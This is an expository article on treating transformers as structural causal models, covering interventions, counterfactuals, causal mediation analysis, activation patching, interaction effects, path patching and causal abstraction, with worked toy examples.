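# Causal Abstraction and Counterfactual Analysis of Transformer Internals

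## A transformer written as a structural causal model

In causal analysis of a neural network, researchers change values inside the network and recompute the rest to study how it produces its outputs. They apply it mainly to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. The concepts come from a general theory of cause and effect that statisticians, epidemiologists and economists also use, and its basic object is the structural causal model, or SCM. Researchers in most sciences have to guess at a system's SCM, whereas a transformer's is stored on disk in full, though it is far too large for anyone to understand by reading it.

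### Interventions and counterfactuals

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines an SCM as a set of background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; a probability distribution over U; a set of variables V inside the model; and, for each variable in V, a function that computes its value from some of the other variables. The model's graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly. If the graph has no loops, the values of U determine the values of all variables in V.

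The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a gas grill that can be written as a small SCM. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas supply is on, and 0 otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. If the meat is on the grill, it cooks to the level of the flame. With the knob at 3 and the other conditions met, the flame is at 3 and the meat is well done.

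An intervention replaces the function that sets a variable, most simply with a fixed value. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, so that the flame is low regardless of the gas level. In the model, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" and recompute. The meat now comes out rare. The gas level is still 3 because changes travel only in the direction of the arrows. The usual notation for this intervention is do(flame = 1).

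A counterfactual is about a particular case that has already happened. Suppose Y = X + U, where U is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and we observe X = 1 and Y = 3. Then U must have been 2, and if X had been 0 with U unchanged, Y would have been 2. This calculation has three steps: abduction (inferring the background values from what happened), action (intervening) and prediction (recomputing). Without an observed case, we can't infer U, so we can predict only that setting X to 0 will make Y 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability.

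### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what we can infer about Y from observing X. Intervention concerns how setting X affects Y. Counterfactual questions concern what Y would have been in a particular case if X had been different.

Evidence at one level does not in general settle questions at the next. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the gap between association and intervention with an invented drug. Of the patients who took it, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, and if no one did, 40% would. The comparison reverses because doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. No one could infer the drug's harm from the observed rates alone, because a different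 set of functions, in which the drug works, could have produced the same rates.

Two very small models show the difference between interventions and counterfactuals. In both, X and a hidden variable U are independent fair coins. In a model from Bareinboim and colleagues, Y copies U and ignores X. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives a model in which Y is 1 when X and U match and 0 when they differ. In both models, Y is 1 half the time whether we leave X alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, so a randomised trial of any size would find no effect. But flipping X would have flipped Y in every case in the second model and in none in the first.

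Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. If we draw an SCM at random from any smooth distribution, then with probability 1 the lower levels leave some higher-level questions unanswered. Ibeling and Icard add as a corollary that statistical data cannot verify any assumption that would in general let us infer counterfactual probabilities from experiments.

There are two exceptions. If Y always equals X, with no noise of its own, experiments also determine the counterfactuals. And anyone who knows the functions themselves can compute the answer to a question at any level. Bareinboim and colleagues consider that kind of knowledge essentially hopeless to obtain in many practical settings, but someone analyzing a transformer has it from the start.

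### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A transformer does this by turning each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passing one vector per position through a stack of layers. The vector at a position, as the layers update it, is called the residual stream.

Each layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information between positions: a head computes weights over the current position and all earlier ones, and outputs a weighted mix of what it extracts from them. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", a small network in its own right) works on one position at a time. Heads and MLP layers alike add their outputs to the stream and leave what was already there in place. With l for the layer and t for the position, and ignoring some rescaling, a typical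 layer computes

a(l, t) = Attention( z(l−1, 1), …, z(l−1, t) )

m(l, t) = MLP( z(l−1, t) + a(l, t) )

z(l, t) = z(l−1, t) + a(l, t) + m(l, t)

where z is the residual stream, a is the summed output of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of its MLP layer.

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Computing the logits from the tokens is called a forward pass. To generate text, a sampling procedure draws one token from the probabilities, appends it to the prompt and starts another forward pass.

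### The forward pass as an SCM

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe a transformer as a structural causal model in *The Hydra Effect*. The prompt corresponds to the background variables U. The variables V are the activations, which are the outputs of heads and layers, together with the logits. The functions are the network's computations, with the trained weights as constants, and the arrows follow the network's connections. Since attention never takes input from later positions, no arrow runs from a later token to an earlier one. Overwriting an activation and letting the rest of the forward pass run is then an intervention in the textbook sense.

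Given the weights, the prompt fixes every activation in the forward pass, so abduction is trivial and computing a counterfactual takes one more run on the same prompt with one component, such as an attention head, set to another value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) leave probability out of their theory in *Causal Abstraction* because the networks they have in mind are deterministic.

The difference between intervention and counterfactual matters again when one averages effects over prompts. If a component raises the score of the right answer by 2 on half of a dataset and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero, much as in the model with the matching coins. An analyst can measure the effect on each prompt, which nobody can do for each patient in a drug trial, but a study that reports only the average leaves out these differences.

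Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are more guarded in *Position*, arguing that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. They illustrate the three levels with a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusals, this shows only that refusal is decodable there. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the replacement affects refusal under the tested conditions. The counterfactual question is what change of activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that tricked it into complying. Any candidate change is easy to check by running the model with it, and Joshi and colleagues accept that a successful run settles the matter for that forward pass. Their caution still seems right for untested changes and prompts, because we can compute each answer from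 the model's functions, but a few answers don't establish a general claim.

Noise enters through sampling. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, separates the generation of each token into computing a distribution and drawing from it. At temperature 0, the model in effect always takes the top-scoring token, so the draw is at least approximately deterministic. At any higher temperature, a counterfactual about the finished text has to account for the draw, and researchers disagree about how.

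### Routes around a component

Substituting each layer's equations into the next shows that the final residual stream at a position is the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP layers have added there. This shapes nearly all the methods. A component at the final position can affect the logits directly as well as through later components. As McGrath and colleagues point out, the effect of a component at an earlier position must pass through at least one attention head to cross between positions.

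The same addition lets information flow past a component. In a plain chain, X → Z → Y, fixing Z cuts X off from Y completely. In a transformer, the prompt can still reach the logits by other routes when a head's output is fixed. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied has 32 layers, hence 64 attention and MLP layers in sequence, and a route from the last token to the logits can pass through or skip each one. That makes 2^64 routes, about 18 billion billion, before counting any that cross between positions. Blocking them all at some depth would require overwriting the whole residual stream at every position. This would replace the entire state of the computation, so it would not show which part of the state mattered.

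The effect of changing one component always depends on the activations in the rest of the network, so an analyst has to decide which of them to hold fixed.

### Choosing the variables

The analyst also has to decide what counts as a component. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the network's computation graph as the full causal graph and allows a node to be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or some grouping of these. The choice changes the causal claims one can make. Even whether one variable directly causes another depends on the chosen set of variables, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because adding a variable in between can turn a direct cause into an indirect one.

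*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) stated as a proposition that every feedforward network has a corresponding SCM with one function per neuron, and credited earlier work with modelling networks as causal graphs. It then removed the hidden neurons by substituting each function into the next until only inputs and outputs remained. That suited its purpose of measuring the average effect of an input feature on the output. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) still treats networks as SCMs to quantify the influence of input features. The 2019 reduction is the wrong one for studying a network's internals because it removes them.

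One can also treat constants, such as a network's weights, as variables. In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues intervened on the weights of image classifiers by switching off the connections that leave a neuron, and tested whether the output changed significantly.

A variable can be a quantity computed from several neurons rather than a physical part of the network. Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and 1, and later layers use their sum. We can describe the same pair by its sum, 4, and its difference, 2. Setting the sum to 6 while keeping the difference at 2 gives the neurons the values 4 and 2, which changes both neurons but only one variable in the new description. More generally, we can overwrite a subspace of activations, meaning one or more directions in the space of activation vectors, while leaving the perpendicular directions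 unchanged. Geiger and colleagues extended the existing theory to cover such cases because standard interventions replace a variable's whole function and so cannot isolate a quantity spread over overlapping sets of neurons.

No rule determines how finely to divide the network into components. McGrath and colleagues worked with whole layers, which they thought was probably too coarse. Treating the entire network as a single component would account for all of its behaviour without explaining any of it. Mueller and colleagues exclude that case as trivial and look for explanations that use as little of the network as possible while covering as many inputs as possible.

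### Two prompts and a score

Most experiments need a replacement value for the component, which usually comes from running the network on a second prompt. The prompt under study is the base prompt, and the one that supplies the replacement is the source prompt. Activation patching means running the network on the base prompt with a component's activation taken from the source prompt.

A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). A base prompt might be "John and Mary went out; John gave a drink to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a source prompt whose natural completion is "John". Only that word differs between the prompts, so it causes any difference in their activations.

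Researchers often score the outcome with the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It should be positive on the base prompt and negative on the source prompt. Because softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same total, the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a logit difference of 3 means that the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John". The logit difference does not change when both logits shift by the same amount, so patching a component that makes names in general more likely, without favouring either one, can leave it unchanged.

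Writing the network as an SCM gives every such experiment an exact meaning, and one could run millions of them. As Geiger and colleagues remark, in one sense nothing about the causes of a network's behaviour is hidden at the lowest level, since its weights and activation functions account for all of it. But people still lack an explanation they can follow, and researchers have looked for one in two ways. In causal mediation analysis, they measure how much of an effect passes through a given component. For example, if changing the second name switches the answer from "Mary" to "John", they measure how much of the switch goes through a particular head. In causal abstraction, they start with an algorithm, such as "find the name that occurs twice and output the other one", and test whether it describes what the network does.

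## Measuring the effect that passes through a component

Epidemiologists use causal mediation analysis to split a treatment's effect into the part that works through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. For a transformer, the treatment is a change of prompt, the mediator is a component, and the outcome is a score such as the logit difference. The analysis compares two conditions and lets everything outside the component take the values it has under one of them.

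### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first presented in 2001) discusses a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. To measure the drug's direct effect, we can hold the aspirin constant and change the drug. This doesn't work for the indirect effect, because the direct effect still operates whatever we hold constant. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug.

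Write a for the treatment, a′ for the baseline, M for the mediator and Y for the outcome. M(a) is the value the mediator takes under treatment. Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome under treatment when the mediator has the value it would have had at baseline. This is a nested counterfactual, since the value of M comes from a condition other than the one that determines the rest of the model. When the two conditions agree, nothing has changed, so Y(a, M(a)) is just Y(a). Four effects follow:

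- Total effect: TE = Y(a) − Y(a′)
- Pure direct effect: PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)
- Pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The PIE and the NIE both measure the effect of moving the mediator between the same two values, but everything else is held at baseline for the PIE and under treatment for the NIE.

Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug and recovers only with both. Treatment makes this patient recover, so TE = 1. The drug alone has no effect (PDE = 0), and neither does aspirin alone (PIE = 0), so the two pure effects do not add up to the total. Taking the aspirin away from the treated patient prevents recovery, so NIE = 1.

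Authors use the name "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. Pearl used it for the quantity called the PIE here. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele reserved it for the effect measured under treatment, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, follow him, as do the definitions above. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the PIE the "pure" natural indirect effect and the NIE the "total" natural indirect effect. Mueller and colleagues use only the term "indirect effect", which they define as the score on a prompt minus the score on the same prompt with the mediator replaced. This equals the NIE if the prompt is the treatment and the replacement comes from the baseline. Robins and Richardson (2010) note in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* that Pearl also took over an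 existing definition of the pure direct effect and renamed it "natural". Comparing results from different papers therefore requires checking whether the baseline or the treatment set the rest of the system.

Medical researchers can usually measure only the total effect. Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that randomising the treatment does not separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each patient receives both treatments in turn. Pearl explains that we can learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take on the drug only by giving that patient the drug, and then the patient is no longer untreated. In a transformer, one forward pass does not affect the next, so we can run both prompts, copy an activation from one run to the other and measure the nested counterfactual.

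### Record, replace, rerun, compare

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes activation patching as an experiment with two prompts and three forward passes. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. Record: run the source prompt, here the one about the Eiffel Tower, and save its activations. Run the base prompt, about the Colosseum, to get its normal output.
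2. Replace: start the base prompt again, and at one layer and position overwrite the activation with the saved one.
3. Rerun: let the model recompute everything downstream.
4. Compare: see how far the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" have moved from their values in the normal run.

Researchers usually repeat this for every layer and position and for many pairs of prompts.

The choice of source prompt determines what the experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares several source prompts for the Colosseum prompt. Activations from "The Louvre is in" show where the model handles the landmark. Activations from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" show where it stores the language, and the model may recall the city with the same components in both languages. If a component has the same activation on the source prompt and the original,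 patching it changes nothing, however much the model relies on it.

The same goes for indirect object identification. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" leaves the task intact, because one name still occurs twice. Changing it to "Charlie" removes the repetition, so the experiment can also identify components that detect repeated names.

The clean prompt, a, produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt, a′, is an altered version of it. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt with the component's clean activation. The output is Y(a′, M(a)), and its gain over the corrupted run is the PIE. Noising runs the clean prompt with the component's corrupted activation. The output is Y(a, M(a′)), and the loss relative to the clean run is the NIE. These two outputs and those of the two unpatched runs are enough to compute all the effects defined so far.

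Some experimenters instead overwrite a component's activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. These replacements can show that a component matters, but a dataset average is not the component's value on any particular prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore do not count the result as measuring either indirect effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. An activation can pass either test without passing the other.

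### The interaction effect

Suppose the component is an attention head. It adds its output h to the residual stream, where it joins r, the sum of everything else present at that point: the stream from before the layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. The edges that carry r are the component's bypass. (For an MLP layer, r is the stream the layer reads from.) Later layers receive only the sum r + h. Write Φ(r, h) for the final score and mark corrupted values with a prime. The four runs are then

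- clean: Φ(r, h)
- denoised: Φ(r′, h)
- noised: Φ(r, h′)
- corrupted: Φ(r′, h′)

The two indirect effects are

PIE = Φ(r′, h) − Φ(r′, h′)

NIE = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h′)

Both measure what happens when h replaces h′, with a corrupted bypass in the PIE and a clean one in the NIE. Their difference is the interaction effect:

INT = NIE − PIE = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r′, h) − Φ(r, h′) + Φ(r′, h′)

The PDE is Φ(r, h′) − Φ(r′, h′). If we add it to the NIE, the noised score Φ(r, h′) cancels and the total effect remains. So TE = PDE + NIE, and replacing NIE with PIE + INT gives

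TE = PIE + PDE + INT

INT is the part of the total effect that appears only when the component and its bypass are both clean.

Two toy networks show how large the difference can be. In both, the component M and the bypass B are 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. One network multiplies M and B, and the other takes their maximum.

| | M | B | Y = M × B | Y = max(M, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
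| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoised run | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noised run | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PIE | | | 0 | 1 |
| NIE | | | 1 | 0 |
| PDE | | | 0 | 1 |
| INT | | | 1 | −1 |
| TE | | | 1 | 1 |

In the multiplying network, which behaves like the patient with the aspirin, M accounts for none of the effect when measured by denoising and all of it when measured by noising. The results are reversed in the network that takes the maximum. If the network added M and B instead, both indirect effects would be 1 and INT would be 0.

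Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as logic gates. If a component C computes "A and B", denoising A alone doesn't restore the output because B is still corrupted, but noising either input breaks it. If C computes "A or B", noising A alone doesn't break the output because B is still clean, but denoising either input restores it. They recommend noising to find the parts of an AND circuit and denoising to find those of an OR circuit. Someone exploring an unfamiliar network has good reason to run both, because they don't know in advance which kind of circuit it contains.

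A null result alone is therefore weak evidence. *PatchLens* states that if the patched output does not change, the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere. But in the multiplying network, denoising M leaves the output at 0 even though M carries half of what the answer requires.

An imaginary circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows a further asymmetry. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". When the corrupted prompts are random words, noising identifies the embeddings of both words (the vectors that enter the first layer), the head and the neuron, but denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head brings back "Nobel" without "Peace", while the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of everything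 before it. A component late in a network may therefore have a high PIE because of computation that earlier components did.

The sign of INT roughly indicates a component's role. It is positive when a clean bypass makes the component more helpful and negative when the bypass makes it redundant. But components that behave differently can have the same sign. In GPT-2, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive INT both in heads that help only when others are active and in heads that push towards the wrong name, whose harm the rest of the network partly offsets.

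If we dropped INT and ranked components by PIE, the effect that passes through the component alone, both inputs in an AND circuit would score zero and only the component that combines them would get credit. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that interaction is informative in medicine, though statisticians often treat it as a nuisance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of networks. This seems right, because when the result requires both M and B, no fact about the network determines how much of it is due to M.

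### When the interaction is small

INT depends on how far the component moves between the prompts, how far the bypass moves, and how strongly the computation after them curves. Let δM = h − h′ and δB = r − r′ be the two changes, and let Ψ(z) be the final score as a function of the residual stream z to which the component writes. The streams in the four runs are the corners of a parallelogram with sides δM and δB. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

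INT = δMᵀ H δB

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The curvature at a point is the largest absolute second derivative over all directions.

The proof starts by writing INT as the difference between the PIE and the NIE, which are the changes in Ψ along opposite sides of the parallelogram. Each change is the integral of Ψ's slope in the direction δM, and the difference in that slope between the two sides is the integral of its rate of change in the direction δB. INT is therefore a second derivative of Ψ averaged over the parallelogram. The formula requires Ψ to be smooth, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues check that the standard transformer operations are smooth. The maximum in the toy network is not smooth, so the formula does not cover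 it, although the definition of INT still applies.

In the multiplying network, the relevant second derivative is 1 everywhere, so INT is the change in M times the change in B. If both rise from 0 to 1, INT is 1. If both rise only from 0.9 to 1, INT is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, while the PIE is 0.09 and the NIE is 0.1. The network still contains an AND gate, but the two directions of patching now nearly agree. When Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in 2020, they assumed no interaction and found that PIE and NIE were nearly equal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this near-equality to prompts that differed in a single pronoun, "she" or "he". Close agreement between noising and denoising on such prompts therefore doesn't show that the component works independently of the others.

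INT is zero if the component or its bypass does not change between prompts. It is also zero if their effects on the score add up, as they do when the later computation is a linear function plus a constant. INT is often near zero in transformers built by Tracr, a program that compiles code into transformer weights. Tracr stores each variable of the code in its own directions of the residual stream, so most operations read one changing quantity at a time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no INT above 0.00001 in 99 of 129 compiled networks. They warn that benchmarks built from such networks probably do not reflect the interactions in trained ones.

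The function Ψ includes the score, so the choice of score affects INT too. Suppose a model choosing between two names has a logit difference of 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the component and the bypass each add 3. Measured in logits, PIE and NIE are both 3 and INT is 0. The probability of the right name is 50% in the corrupted run, about 95% with one contribution restored and 99.8% with both. Measured in probabilities, PIE is therefore 45 percentage points, NIE is 4.5 and INT is about −41. The component looks redundant in probabilities because the bypass alone already raises the probability to about 95%, which leaves little room for a further increase.

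### Patching several components at once

Researchers often rank components by their individual effects, collect the best into a "circuit" and test it by noising everything outside. Individual effects do not determine the result of such a test. For a set C of components patched together in a clean run, Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive

loss from noising C = Σ NIE + Σ xINT = Σ PIE + Σ INT + Σ xINT

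The sums of NIE, PIE and INT run over the components in C. The sum of the cross-component interaction, xINT, runs over every subset of two or more of those components. For a pair, xINT is the change in one component's NIE once the other has been noised.

We can treat M and B in the toy networks as two components and noise both. In the multiplying network, noising either one lowers the output by 1, and noising both still lowers it by only 1, so xINT is −1. In the network with the maximum, noising either one leaves the output unchanged, but noising both lowers it by 1, so xINT is +1. These signs are the reverse of INT's because INT is the component's effect in a clean setting minus its effect in a corrupted one, and xINT subtracts in the opposite order.

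Measuring only individual effects and pairwise interactions can miss effects that involve three or more components. If the output is the maximum of three components, noising any one or two of them causes no loss, so every individual effect and pairwise interaction is zero. Noising all three destroys the answer, and the formula assigns the entire loss to the interaction of the triple. Ten components have 1,013 subsets of two or more, and the 26 components in the best-known circuit for indirect object identification have about 67 million. That is too many to measure, so a search has to start from some idea of which components do similar jobs.

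### Effects along chosen paths

A component's effect can still reach the output by many routes, through later heads and MLP layers. Pearl extended direct and indirect effects to any chosen set of paths by switching off edges of the graph instead of fixing variables. The variable at the receiving end of a switched-off edge gets the value its parent would have had at baseline, while the other edges work normally. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the treatment in this modified model.

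In Pearl's example, X affects Z, both X and Z affect W, and both Z and W affect Y. To measure the effect along X → Z → W → Y alone, we compute W from the new value of Z and the old value of X. We then compute Y from the new value of W and the old value of Z, so the calculation uses both values of Z.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable in this position a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it has to take different values along different paths. It is a variable other than the treatment, with an active path leading to it from the treatment and both an active and a blocked path leading from it to the outcome. Their medical example is the effect that AZT, a drug for AIDS, would have on survival if patients got only the antibiotics they would have received without it. AZT can cause pneumonia, for which doctors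 prescribe antibiotics. Pneumonia is the recanting witness because it affects survival directly at the level it has with AZT, while the antibiotics respond to the level it would have had without AZT.

They prove that no experiments on the variables can determine such an effect in general. They construct two models in which a variable R equals 1 in two thirds of untreated cases and one third of treated cases, so experiments on R give the same results in both. But treatment flips R in every case in one model and in only a third of cases in the other. They then add a variable V that copies R, and an outcome that is 1 if R, V or an independent fair coin is 1. If treatment affects the outcome only through V, the outcome for treated cases is always 1 in the model where R always flips, but only five times in six in the other.

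Every component in a transformer has a recanting witness: the residual stream entering its layer, which both feeds the component and flows past it. When we denoise the component, its output reflects the stream from the clean prompt, while the bypass carries the stream from the corrupted prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore suspect that the NIE does not isolate a component's own contribution. They prove that the PIE is the path-specific effect that remains when the bypass edges are switched off.

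We can still compute the effect in a transformer when there is a recanting witness. Robins and Richardson point out that, for a pure direct effect, the problem can disappear if the witness's value under treatment is a known function of its value at baseline. We don't need to know that function for a transformer because we can run the prompts and record both values, whereas a medical researcher would need assumptions about how they are related. However, the computation mixes clean and corrupted activations in a way that may not occur on any prompt, and the effect depends on which mixture the analyst picks.

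### Path patching

Path patching applies the idea of path-specific effects to transformers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to test whether one attention head, the sender, influences the output through a particular receiver, such as a later head. They record the heads' activations on the original prompt and on an altered one. Then they run the original prompt with the sender's activation taken from the altered prompt and all other heads frozen at their original values, and save the value the receiver would compute. Finally, they run the original prompt again with the receiver set to the saved value and measure the change in the logit difference.

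Freezing the other heads blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. The MLP layers are still recomputed, so an effect that counts as direct in this procedure may have passed through them. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, Wang and colleagues use the final state of the residual stream as the receiver.

Path patching can distinguish some circuits that ordinary patching can't. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two circuits with components A and B. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and boosts or dampens the signal. The results of patching A and B one at a time look the same in both cases. Path patching can separate them by patching only the direct path from A to the output, which exists only in the second circuit.

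Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each path to the output. They give each occurrence its own label:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

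When all four are set to the same input, this is the original network. To test the claim that f₁ doesn't use f₀'s output, we replace only x₃ with its value from another prompt and check whether the result changes.

Let f₀ double its input and f₁ square it, with x = 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The clean output is 3² + 2 + 1 = 12. Corrupting x₃, the path through both layers, lowers the output by 8, to 1² + 2 + 1 = 4. Corrupting x₁, the path that goes through f₀ and skips f₁, lowers it by 2. Corrupting f₀'s output on both paths lowers it by 10, the sum of the two effects. But restoring only x₃ in the corrupted run, whose output is 0, raises the output by 2² = 4, not 8. Path patching separates the routes out of a component, but it does not remove the interaction between routes that meet again in a later layer.

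A hypothesis in this framework is a list of important paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues feed the original prompt to the listed paths and a different prompt to all the others, and the hypothesis predicts that the output will stay the same. They call the average size of the change in output the unexplained effect. The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of the unexplained effect to the average effect of changing the whole prompt, and it can be negative. Both averages use absolute values, because otherwise increases on some prompts would cancel decreases on others. The hypothesis can still fail badly on a few prompts when the average unexplained effect is low.

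Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test a well-known account of how transformers continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, a model should predict "athan". In the simplest explanation, one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and a later "induction head" finds a token that followed an earlier "N" and copies it. In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, they kept only the paths this account requires into the two induction heads they had found. They scored the account on a scale where 0% corresponds to the hypothesis that the induction heads do not matter. The simple account explained 28% of the behaviour. When they also let the induction heads read the current token through the first-layer heads, and cut the marking head off from tokens further back, the figure rose to 49%. The account included real parts of the mechanism,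 but the paths it left out produced more than half of the effect on individual predictions.

These percentages only measure which paths information takes, so two proposed algorithms that send information along the same paths would get the same score, even if they differed in what the heads compute from it.

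## Testing whether an algorithm describes the network

To test an algorithm by causal abstraction, the analyst maps its variables to parts of the network and checks whether corresponding interventions on the algorithm and the network have corresponding effects. The theory originated outside neural network research, in the general scientific problem of relating two causal models that describe the same system at different levels of detail.

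### Two models of one system

A physicist can describe a litre of gas by the motions of about 10^22 molecules, or by its temperature and pressure. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two such descriptions count as causal models of the same system. Their answer uses two maps:

- τ (tau) converts a state of the detailed model into a state of the simpler one. For the gas, it computes the temperature and pressure from the motions of the molecules.
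- ω (omega) converts an intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the simpler one. Speeding up the molecules in a certain way becomes "raise the temperature to this value".

The simpler model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the simpler model

The condition is that we get the same answer whether we intervene on the molecules and then work out the temperature, or translate the intervention and use only the simpler model. Rubenstein and colleagues stated this condition for probability distributions, but for a deterministic network we compare single states.

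The map ω must meet two further conditions. Every intervention on the simpler model must correspond to at least one on the detailed model, because otherwise nobody could carry it out. The map must also preserve order. If one intervention extends another, as removing two light bulbs from a room extends removing one, then the translation of the larger intervention must include the translation of the smaller one. If B is an exact transformation of A, and C of B, then C is an exact transformation of A, so an analyst can simplify a network in several steps.

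Rubenstein and colleagues give a medical example of a failed simplification. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that changed it had contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which harms the heart, and HDL, which protects it. Suppose, for simplicity, that risk equals LDL minus HDL. A diet that sets LDL to 2 and HDL to 1 gives a total of 3 and a risk of 1, while a diet that sets LDL to 1 and HDL to 2 gives the same total and a risk of −1. A model in which only total cholesterol affects risk would predict the same risk for both diets, so it must be wrong about at least one. An algorithm proposed for a network can fail in the same way if it treats internal states with different effects as one state.

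### Matching neurons to variables

An exact transformation lets τ compute one high-level variable from pieces anywhere in the network. Beckers and Halpern defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). They called it "the cleanest and arguably easiest to use", but expected weaker relations to suit some applications better. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes constructive abstraction as perhaps the paradigm case and particularly useful for AI models.

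Constructive abstraction starts from an alignment between a low-level model, here the network, and a high-level model, here the algorithm. The alignment has two parts:

- It sorts the low-level variables into groups that do not overlap. Each high-level variable gets one group, and a further group holds the neurons to ignore.
- For each high-level variable, it supplies a function π that converts the activations of the variable's group into a value of the variable.

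Together, the functions π determine τ and also ω, since an intervention that sets a whole group of neurons becomes an intervention on the matching variable. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if it is an exact transformation of the network under τ and ω. Interventions that set only part of a group, or that set ignored neurons, have no counterpart in the algorithm, so the definition does not constrain their effects.

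### Three operations on a small network

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment is a combination of three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. They demonstrate the operations on a network that computes the larger of two positive numbers:

Y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

Y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

Y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

Z = ½(Y1 + Y2 + Y3)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For the inputs 7 and 2, the three neurons have the values 5, 0 and 9, and the output is 7.

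1. Drop Y3. The output now reads the inputs directly: Z = ½(Y1 + Y2 + x1 + x2).
2. Merge Y1 and Y2 into one variable, Y*, whose value is the pair. For the inputs 7 and 2, Y* is (5, 0).
3. Merge the values of Y*, so that it is 1 if Y1 is positive and 0 otherwise. The output becomes x1 if Y* is 1, and x2 if Y* is 0.

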